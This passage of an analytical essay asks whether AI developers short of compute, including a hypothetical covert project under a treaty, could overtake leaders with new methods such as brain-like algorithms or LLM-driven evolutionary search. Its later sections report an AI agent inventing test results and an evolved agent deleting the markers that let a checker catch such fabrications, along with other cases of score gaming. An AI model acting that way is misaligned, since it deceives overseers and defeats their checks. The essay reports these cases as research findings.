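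Noeri's approach is less ambitious, and closer to specialising than to betting on an unproven method. The Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin have raised $110 million for a system that studies a customer's work and then adjusts the instructions, tools and choice of model for each step, and sometimes the models themselves. It works with other developers' models, both closed and open.

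Another start-up departs further from current practice, and a second may do so. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, founded the first, AMI Labs, in Paris. It raised about $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeCun has long argued that predicting the next word will not produce human-level intelligence. His alternative is a world model, which learns to predict how an abstract summary of a scene will change and is used to plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. The second is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI and which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It has kept its method secret and plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence.

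Funding limits how much compute these companies could have. At $2 an hour, renting one H100 for a year costs $17,520. The table shows how many H100s each company could rent for a year with its entire funding, and how many times as much compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| Start-up | Funding | H100s for one year | OpenAI's compute relative to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $3 billion | 171,000 | 10 times |
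| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 68,000 | 25 times |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 59,000 | 30 times |
| Mirendil | $200 million | 11,000 | 150 times |
| Noeri | $110 million | 6,300 | 280 times |

The real gaps are probably wider, because the companies also pay salaries and will want the money to last more than a year. Together, the five have raised about $5.5 billion, roughly a ninth of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026.

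But a shortage of compute does not explain why these companies exist. Dean, LeCun, Sutskever and the founders of Mirendil all worked at companies with some of the most compute in the world, and gave up that access when they left. They became short of compute because of the projects they chose. The companies' financing fits the earlier argument about investors' appetite for risk.

Their public commitments on safety vary. Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*, reports that Noeri's system explains each change it proposes and that a person must approve the change, as in a code review. This is a specific safeguard, though reviewers may struggle if the changes become too numerous or complex. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which obliges its directors to weigh a public purpose against profit but does not require any particular safety test.

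Safe Superintelligence promised in its founding statement to keep safety ahead of capabilities, but named no measure that outsiders could use to check whether it does. LeCun has proposed building guardrails into the architecture, so that the system would choose actions by minimising a set of cost functions, some of which its designers would fix permanently. Like Zhu, he presents a new architecture as easier to control than a language model, but neither has yet shown this in a system with frontier capabilities.

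### Two precedents

In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, an attempt to overtake American computer companies, above all IBM, with a new method. Japanese firms had mostly followed the Americans by making compatible machines. The ministry planned computers that would run many chains of logical deduction in parallel. They would be programmed in languages descended from Prolog, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The government spent more than $400 million over ten years, and the researchers built working prototypes, the largest with 512 processors.

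They did not overtake anyone. Ordinary workstations improved so quickly that special logic machines lost most of their speed advantage, and few customers wanted software that ran only on them. Interest in AI based on hand-written rules also faded. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. American officials' alarm at the project had helped start Strategic Computing, a programme on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $1 billion from 1983 to 1993. Openly announcing such a project can therefore lead the leader to spend more, even if the project fails.

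Japan's chip manufacturers were among the world's best, so the country was not short of chips. The project is a precedent for a state that is behind and changes its method. It also shows how the average penalty for switching can grow when the proven method keeps improving.

The best-known success is AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in a 2012 contest for programs that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million weights, and they trained it on 1.2 million images for five to six days using two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for computer games. The correct answer was missing from the network's top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the next-best entry. Google bought the team's small company within six months and hired all three.

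AlexNet's rivals did not have large budgets, so its win does not show that a clever method can beat one. AlexNet won partly because it could use much more computing power, while most of its rivals relied on hand-designed image features and had no good way to do so. Its basic method was also more than twenty years old by then, but labelled images and cheap parallel chips had become more available. Judging by the speed of its graphics cards, training AlexNet took very roughly 5 × 10^17 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26, a billion times as many, so a small team can no longer test an idea at the frontier's scale on hardware it could buy in a shop.

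### How often a shortage leads to a switch

Developers short of compute commonly follow the leader's approach. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all develop language models, although they all face limits that should make a gamble on unproven methods more attractive. Research on other methods is also common, but Chinese institutes pursue it alongside their work on language models or, like the SpikingBrain team, build on those models. Start-ups with unusual methods have become less rare since 2024, and some have raised large sums, but two of the five described here sell tools that improve other people's AI.

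Developers very rarely abandon the established approach because they lack compute and then try to overtake the leader with a different one. None of these cases fully fits that description. SpikingBrain was motivated by a lack of compute but was not an attempt to overtake the leader, Safe Superintelligence is trying to overtake but may not have a new method, and AMI Labs chose its method for scientific reasons. A secret military programme might fit better but would not publish its results, so the public record probably misses some attempts.

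The record also comes from a period when it has been unusually easy to follow the leading developers. They sell access to their models, other companies publish theirs, and restricted chips still reach China. Moonshot's success at following is therefore weak evidence of what a covert project under a treaty would do.

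## Whether a new method can make up for missing compute

A developer that abandons the established approach because it has too little compute needs a method that saves about as much compute as the developer lacks. Researchers measure these savings as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for the same performance. If a new method reaches a given score with 10 chips and the old one needs 50, the gain is 5.

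The efficiency gain from a new algorithm can change with scale, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function, f(C). Training with the new algorithm using C/f(C) operations gives the same performance as training with the old one using C operations. A developer with 1/400 of the leader's compute can therefore match the leader only if f(C) is at least 400 at the leader's level of compute and the leader keeps using the old algorithm.

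Whether f stays constant depends on how quickly each algorithm improves with compute. A language model's prediction error, called the loss, falls along a power law towards a minimum that no model can beat. Suppose the part of the loss above that minimum is a·C^(−α) for the old algorithm and b·C^(−β) for the new one. Setting the old algorithm's loss at C equal to the new one's loss at C/f(C) gives

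f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute, so it is worth more to developers with more chips.

### How much past improvements saved

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train language models by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. At face value, that is more than 50 times the reduction needed to make up for a 400-fold gap in compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations had produced the reduction.

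They began with ablations, experiments that change or remove one component at a time. Starting from a small transformer, they varied parts such as the normalisation, the position encoding and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes affected the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, improved compute efficiency 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

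The LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier words. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster with compute, so its advantage over the LSTM grew.

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Loss 3.4 above the minimum | 7.9 | training runs |
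| Loss 2.5 above the minimum | 29 | training runs |
| Compute levels of 2017 | about 77 | fitted curves |
| Compute levels of 2023 | 352 | extrapolation, for an early form of transformer |

As compute increased, transformers with and without the refinements made since 2017 improved at nearly the same rate, so those refinements save a similar proportion of compute at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that model and data should grow together. By 2023 the gain from this correction was about 3.7-fold. Multiplied by the transformer's 352-fold gain, that makes about 1,300-fold, out of a total of 3,360-fold for everything Gundlach and colleagues counted. Because gains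 multiply, they compare logarithms, and on that scale the two changes account for 88% of the total. For a training run of only 10^16 operations, they put the total gain at about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to ten years of faster chips.

These numbers are much less certain at large scale than at small. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, and the 2023 figures extend the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, so a small error in an exponent would change them a lot. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's 22,000, which could reflect better training data or many small innovations that nobody tested. The study does not cover reinforcement learning or written reasoning. However, the rise from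 7.9 to 29 comes from the training runs themselves, so the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale does not depend on the extrapolation.

### A 400-fold gap

Suppose that in 2017 only one developer had the transformer, while a leader with 400 times as much compute still used LSTMs. At the leader's scale, the transformer would have improved compute efficiency by a factor of about 77, but the developer needed a factor of 400 to match the leader.

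The developer would also have gained less than the full 77-fold, because it worked at a smaller scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies that f(C) rises roughly with C^0.35. On that basis, the developer's gain would have been about 32-fold. It would have performed like an LSTM developer with one twelfth of the leader's compute, which is much better than one 400th but still far behind.

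If the leader had adopted the transformer too, it could have repeated its old results with one 77th of the compute, while the small developer would have needed about one tenth to repeat its own. The leader would also still have had 400 times as many chips.

A less pessimistic reading is possible. The extrapolated 352-fold gain would nearly close a 400-fold gap, and would more than close the 200-fold gap that remains when counting only the chips used for AI research. Even in the small experiments, the transformer's gain was easily enough to close a 7-to-1 gap like the one between the United States and China. If a leader had kept using LSTMs until now, the curves imply that it would be at a disadvantage of more than 10,000-fold at the scale of today's largest training runs, although that extrapolation is too long to be reliable.

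A scale-dependent method could let a small developer pass a leader that refuses for many years to change. The transformer is not an example of this, because Google, then one of the best-resourced developers in the world, invented and published it, and other developers were free to use it.

Past gains are also a poor guide to what the next method will save, because their size depends on the method they are measured against. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose gain grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of about 2 relative to ordinary transformers. A developer today needs savings relative to current language models, and a large gain over the methods of 2012 is weak evidence that a new method will provide them.

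### What it costs to invent a method

Developers with few chips can still invent important methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he estimated how many operations the original researchers used for the experiments in their paper and how fast their hardware was.

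The transformer took little compute to develop. Its inventors used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. All their published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in about 28 hours.

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some of those nine did need many chips for a short time. Microsoft's ZeRO, which spreads a large model across chips, used hardware about as fast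 as 50 H100s.

The compute needed to develop new methods is rising. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the operations required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 3.4. Hardware requirements grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. Both grew faster than the price of compute fell. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will take about 10^24 operations, or about a month on 1,000 H100s. A start-up with 5,000 H100s could then run five such efforts at once, and the covert project in *AI 2040*, with 500,000, could run 500.

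That comparison makes small developers' prospects look better than they are, since Barnett counted only published successes. The inventors may have used much more compute on experiments that failed, and later researchers used still more to confirm that the ideas worked in large models. All 36 innovations ended up in models that well-funded companies trained, so somebody tested each of them at scale. Even if failures and follow-up work multiplied the compute needed by ten, the covert project could still run 50 efforts at a time. Barnett also notes an error in the other direction, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to save compute. A shortage would probably lead them to run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner.

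Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could slow it substantially. The two results are compatible because Barnett measured how much compute it takes to invent a method, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how the benefit of a method depends on the compute available to use it. The transformer took almost no compute to invent, but most of its benefit went to developers who could train large models. A developer far behind the leader could well make the next discovery of this kind and still gain less from it than a leader that learned of it later.

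A developer short of compute might find a better method and fail to recognise it. At the smallest scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the transformer's advantage was about a tenth of what it was at the 2017 frontier. Some methods might even perform worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. Small experiments have misled researchers before. Kaplan and his colleagues gave mistaken guidance on model size, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small models used in the original work.

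### The case for AI on a single graphics card

The savings so far all come from neural networks that learn to predict text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that a different kind of learning algorithm could save far more. He expects someone will eventually train an AI with human-level abilities from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train such an AI.

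Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the outer layer that handles language and reasoning, has much the same structure throughout, and Byrnes believes it runs one general learning algorithm. He infers that this algorithm must be fairly simple because the instructions for building the brain fit in the small human genome. People with that one brain design invented farming, science and computers, although evolution had prepared them for none of these. Neuroscientists have not worked out how the cortex learns, so there could be an undiscovered algorithm better than any that AI developers use. Byrnes answers the objection that someone would already have found it by citing ideas that took decades to develop despite being simple in hindsight, such as the modern mathematics of cause and effect.

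Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive results with brain-like AI to superintelligence would take little further research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes thinks an algorithm able to reach human understanding this way could go past it with little extra work. He also thinks such an AI would be much harder to make safe.

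Byrnes's figure of one graphics card is probably the weakest part of his case. One critic estimated, very roughly, that a human brain performs 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. A card that performs 10^14 operations a second would need almost a century for that, so Byrnes must believe that the brain's learning takes far fewer operations. But even on the critic's estimate, a start-up with 5,000 H100s could finish in about two days, and *AI 2040*'s covert project could finish in under half an hour. Under either estimate, almost any serious developer that had the algorithm would have enough compute. The important disagreement is over whether anyone will find the algorithm, and whether the leader will find or copy it soon enough.

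The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers will soon discover how the brain does it. Decades of neuroscience have not produced a simulation with practical uses. Some critics doubt that an undiscovered algorithm explains why the brain learns more efficiently than current AI. Developers have built several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and an updated LSTM, which perform about as well but not clearly better. The critics think this suggests that most progress comes from scale and that architecture matters less than Byrnes thinks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers train all these alternatives in much the same way, by adjusting weights to predict text, and that shared training may be what limits them.

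A stronger reply is that even if a better method exists, its first working version would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain. Developers would then use it on large clusters long before anyone could run it on a gaming card, and they might combine it with language models. On this view, the leader would have automated much of AI research with the new method more than a year before a small group could build a superintelligence at home. The game of Go offers some support. The same critic estimated from the training of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. A developer with many more chips would therefore reach the superhuman level first.

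Byrnes replies that early versions would attract little attention because language models are already so capable that a rival method would look useless until it could do something they cannot. He thinks the method would be nearly finished by then. The critics answer that evolution improves things step by step, so most of the brain's components must have been useful by themselves, and a partial copy should already show some advantage. That argument is suggestive but incomplete, because researchers who copy a machine do not have to add its parts in the same order as its inventors, and a partial copy of a steam engine may not run at all.

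Much of the dispute depends on Byrnes's belief that language models will never reach superintelligence, which he stated without argument. He expected them to remain research tools comparable to programming software. The largest laboratories have since started using them to design and run AI experiments, which counts against that part of his forecast. This use also makes it more likely that a leader's AI systems will find a better algorithm first, though it does not refute his claim about the brain.

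### When a new method might arrive, and who would use it first

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander estimates how long a new paradigm might take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. The transformer was nine years old at the time, so the rule suggests a wait of about nine years for an equally important advance. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a wait of about 16 years for an advance of that size.

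The rule also gives a chance for any other period. If t years have passed since the last advance, the chance of another within r years is

r / (t + r).

The chance of an advance like the transformer within three years is 3/12, or 25%, and the chance of one like deep learning reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander therefore puts the chance of a sufficient new paradigm within three to five years at 25%, even assuming that language models cannot reach human-level AI. He thinks progress will probably be faster, because there are far more AI researchers than before and AI systems can increasingly help them.

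A rule that uses only the time since the last advance gives little information about when the next one will come. Its estimate also depends on which advances count. Alexander's own list includes chatbots in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024, and starting from those would give much shorter waits. More importantly for a developer far behind the leader, the rule estimates when someone will make the discovery but not who that will be. Even an advance as large as the transformer might be too small to close a 400-fold gap.

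Alexander expects the leaders to benefit quickly from a new method. Developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building up to the necessary scale, and the leaders now have the data centers. If someone invented a better method in 2030, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could soon give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain. He also thinks the laboratories already know of many candidate methods, and would spend a few confused months trying them if larger language models stopped improving.

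While scaling works, a developer far behind the leader may be almost alone in developing an alternative, but the leader keeps improving. When scaling stops working, the leader becomes easier to catch but starts testing the same alternatives with hundreds of times as many chips. In either case, the developer needs to keep its method secret long enough to use it. That would be difficult for a start-up that publishes papers or sells a product, but a covert project would be secret anyway.

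### The estimate for a covert project

*AI 2040* estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that their owner gains a decisive advantage. Without a treaty, the companies would have got there much sooner. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project, about a year after the date of the scenario's agreement.

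Compute is the main reason for the difference. The covert project has about 1/200th as many chips as approved developers use for AI research. If progress were proportional to research compute, work that takes the approved developers one year would take the project 200 years. The estimate therefore allows for some combination of diminishing returns to compute and learning from published research.

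Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also support treating compute as the driver. They model the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation organisation METR of the longest tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. In their model, compute improves AI both directly and by enabling the research that produces better algorithms. The time horizon and training compute have both grown at constant rates since 2019, and from this they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional. If compute grew half as fast, so would the time horizon. A hidden project that could hardly add chips would then make very slow progress by itself.

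Whitfill and colleagues leave an important gap in their model by excluding from the start the possibility that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without more compute. They also describe their experimental evidence as limited. Data on two quantities that have both grown steadily for six years cannot show whether one caused the other or something else, such as the number of researchers, drove both.

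The forecasters' estimate depends on how many chips the project has. The branch with 500,000 H100e is below their own median estimate of what China could divert, which was 1.5 million H100e before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some of the chips. With 1.5 million, the gap in research compute would narrow from 200-fold to about 67-fold. By the rough calculation for 2017, the transformer alone would have closed a gap of that size.

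Ordinary progress in algorithms would help the project too. Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan warns that AI which needs a data center the size of a city today might later need only a university's computers, and that no one could then enforce a treaty by counting chips. How fast this could happen is very uncertain. At the 2.8-fold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance would fall 400-fold in about six years. The same fall would take about eight years at the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues calculate, and about 20 at the rate they find for very small training runs. Even then, the project would only have reached the leader's starting level, and in the scenario the treaty holds back the research that the project could copy.

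The estimate's most important assumption is that the project does not find a radically better method. One critic of the plan pointed out that a human brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. With an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, 500,000 chips could run hundreds of thousands of human-level AI systems, and the project would no longer need ten years. By Lindy's Law, the chance that someone makes an advance as large as the transformer within ten years is 10/19, or about 53%. A brain-like algorithm would be a much larger advance, and nobody has a good way to estimate its probability.

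Readers of the scenario disagreed about how likely a new method is to make up for missing compute. One thought that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that restrictions on large data centers would therefore fail. Another thought the forecasters were right to give this little weight, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated a similar figure, 88%, but it is based on two past changes to one family of methods. A new family could have a different relationship between compute and performance, as the transformer did when it replaced the LSTM.

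The day after the scenario came out, its lead author published a list of open research questions (Larsen 2026, *Plan A*). He writes that members of the forecasting team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. He thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably.

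## Open-ended evolutionary search

A developer far behind the leader needs a much better algorithm, and open-ended evolutionary search can look for one automatically. It is inspired by biological evolution, which produced human intelligence without aiming for it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) argues that AI will need similar inventiveness to surpass people. The paper calls a system open-ended if an observer keeps finding its products both new and learnable. Television static doesn't qualify, because it is always new but has no pattern to learn.

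### How the loop works

Most versions repeat the same five steps:

1. An archive stores the candidates found so far, such as programs. It may start with only one.
2. A rule picks a parent from the archive. It usually favours high scores but gives weaker candidates some chance.
3. A source of variation changes the parent to produce a child. Older systems made random changes, while recent ones ask a language model for an edit.
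4. An evaluator runs the child and scores it.
5. Another rule decides whether the child enters the archive, based on its quality, its novelty or both.

A search that keeps only the best candidate can get stuck, because a mediocre design sometimes leads to an excellent one several changes later. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two common ways to preserve variety. Island models evolve several populations separately and occasionally move candidates between them. MAP-Elites groups candidates by a trait such as program length and keeps the best in each group, so long programs compete only with other long programs.

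### Evolving a mind from random beginnings

The most ambitious version would start with random networks and select for intelligence until a mind emerged. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to repeat what evolution did. She assumed that the nervous systems of all animals alive at a given time together performed about 10^25 operations a second, for about a billion years. The total is roughly 10^41 operations, or 200 trillion times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

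The covert project in *AI 2040*, running 500,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, would need about 16 trillion years. All the world's chips in that scenario would need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

Cotra's figure could be much too high for an engineered search, since engineers could select directly for intelligence and evolution did not. But even if their search were a million times as efficient as evolution, the covert project would need 16 million years. This version is a very poor choice for a developer short of compute.

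### Evolving code with a language model

Evolutionary search becomes affordable when a pretrained language model generates the changes to be tested. Random changes to a program usually break it, but a language model can generate the kind of change a programmer might make. A developer that uses someone else's model also avoids paying for pretraining.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind, also called AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. A fast Gemini model proposes many edits, and a stronger one proposes fewer but better ones. Google DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a faster way to multiply matrices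 that cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's TPU chips, and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google has offered it for sale to all its cloud customers since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

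Developers without access to Google's AlphaEvolve can use open-source versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and performs well for its cost with open-weight models. A covert project could run it on its own chips without contacting a foreign company.

However, the known savings in training compute are tiny compared with the gap that a developer far behind the leader must close. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a search through about 900 programs cut the time to train a small language model from 175.2 seconds to 172.7, or 1.4%. At 1% each, a developer would need about 600 non-overlapping improvements to make up for a 400-fold gap in compute. Klarna's result shows that larger gains are possible on code that engineers have optimised less. But a leader can run the same search with more chips, and each percentage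 point saves it more compute.

It is also unclear how much of the success comes from evolution and how much from the language model. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, tested three evolutionary methods on five tasks against asking the model for thousands of independent solutions and keeping the best. Researchers usually give both approaches the same number of attempts, but an evolutionary attempt uses about six times as many tokens, because the model must first process an existing program and part of the archive.

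When both sides processed the same amount of text, evolution scored at most 5% higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons and slightly lower in one. It scored 23% to 28% higher in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. These margins may be too low, since evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison stopped.

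The Heilbronn result suggests that evolution can help a lot on some problems. The last doubling of independent attempts improved the score by only 1.37%. If every further doubling did the same, matching evolution's smallest margin there would take about 15 more doublings, or over 30,000 times as much compute. A developer looking for a new learning algorithm can't know in advance whether its problem is more like Heilbronn or the other four tasks.

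### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

The system evolves coding agents, which are Python programs that give a language model instructions and tools. The language model never changes. The first agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could only run commands and edit files. In each round, OpenAI's o1 model examines a task that the chosen parent agent failed and suggests one general improvement, which the parent then writes into a copy of its own code.

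Each child first attempts 10 programming tasks. Children that do well enough attempt 50 more, and the strongest attempt another 140. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance that the system picks a given agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker but less explored agent.

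Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench contains real problems from open-source Python projects, while Polyglot contains shorter exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions of the method that each lacked one part.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
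| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Useful discoveries included a tool that replaces an exact piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and a method of making several attempts and choosing the best.

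The archive seems to matter a great deal, but some of the full system's advantage may come from extra spending. A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 with the full system, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the version in which the starting agent made every change.

The improvements also depend partly on the model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point each. Some changes probably only made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

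The run took two weeks and cost $22,000, which is low for a company. A start-up renting 5,000 H100s at $2 an hour would spend that much in just over two hours. However, the best evolved agent did about as well as the best open-source agent that people had designed, which solved 51% of the same SWE-bench tasks. The method makes better use of an existing model but doesn't replace the compute that trained it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training code, but did not try this because training models takes so much compute.

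Later systems extend the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), evaluates an agent by how well its descendants do. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), hyperagents can also edit the procedure that modifies them, which brings them closer to full recursive self-improvement.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution can also replace reinforcement learning in the training of a language model. An evolution strategy makes many copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that helped:

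new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise),

with each score measured relative to the group's average. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to tune all the weights of models with billions of them in this way.

The method only requires running the model, without the backward pass that ordinary training needs. This saves memory, and the machines need to exchange little more than scores and the random seeds that generated the noise, so the method could suit a developer with weak or scattered chips. But the developer would still need a pretrained model, and the method does not reduce the cost of pretraining, which is the most expensive part of building a model from scratch.

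An evolution strategy optimises a single score and keeps no archive, so it is not open-ended. It produces an ordinary language model, so existing behavioural tests and interpretability tools still apply. For safety purposes, it departs less from the established approach than the other methods here.

### Selection for whatever the test rewards

An evolutionary search favours anything that raises the score, including mistakes in the test. Researchers knew this long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which Joel Lehman and many colleagues compiled, collects cases in which evolving programs exploited bugs or defeated an experimenter's intentions. In one, the biologist Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made digital organisms copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment. The organisms evolved to stop copying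 when they received the test environment's inputs, so they passed the test but still copied quickly everywhere else.

In a similar case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests, and invented the results, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues used evolution to try to stop these false reports. The agent's code added markers to its record of every real tool call. When the model invented a call, it tended to imitate the markers in its own text, where a checking program could find them.

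One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 legitimately. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Without the markers, the checker could not detect the false reports, so they could continue. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when the program was visible.

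Selection can also spread an exploit through a population. In the transaction-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues studied, the top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same trick, as did more than a third of all candidates. After the team excluded such programs, evolution's advantage over the baseline fell from fivefold to 2%.

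*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who set up more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and calls gaming the score a frequent failure. In one case the evolved code redefined what the length of a list meant. In safety research, Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small programs that detect misuse from a model's internal numbers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports gaming there too, along with smaller gains on new data than the search had suggested.

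Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, so these cases don't show that evolution is worse than the established approach. Evolved programs may be easier to correct, because someone can read the code and delete the part that causes the unwanted behavior, while reinforcement learning can spread that behavior across billions of weights. This advantage would disappear if the search evolved neural networks instead.

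### Searching without a fixed objective

AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine each use a fixed score that people can inspect. A fully open-ended search would also invent new problems and reward novelty for its own sake, which would make its results harder to steer.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain the difficulty by distinguishing what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction rather than intelligence. It produced people who have aims of their own, and many of them use birth control to avoid reproducing. Ecoffet and colleagues regard some of this divergence as good, since it lets people value things like justice that don't increase reproduction. But for a designer who controls only the reward, the outcome can go wrong if the search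 rewards something other than what the designer wants, or if the agents pursue something other than what the search rewards.

They consider it an open question whether anyone can control such a search without losing its creativity, and the evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control pests did great ecological damage and failed to control the pests.

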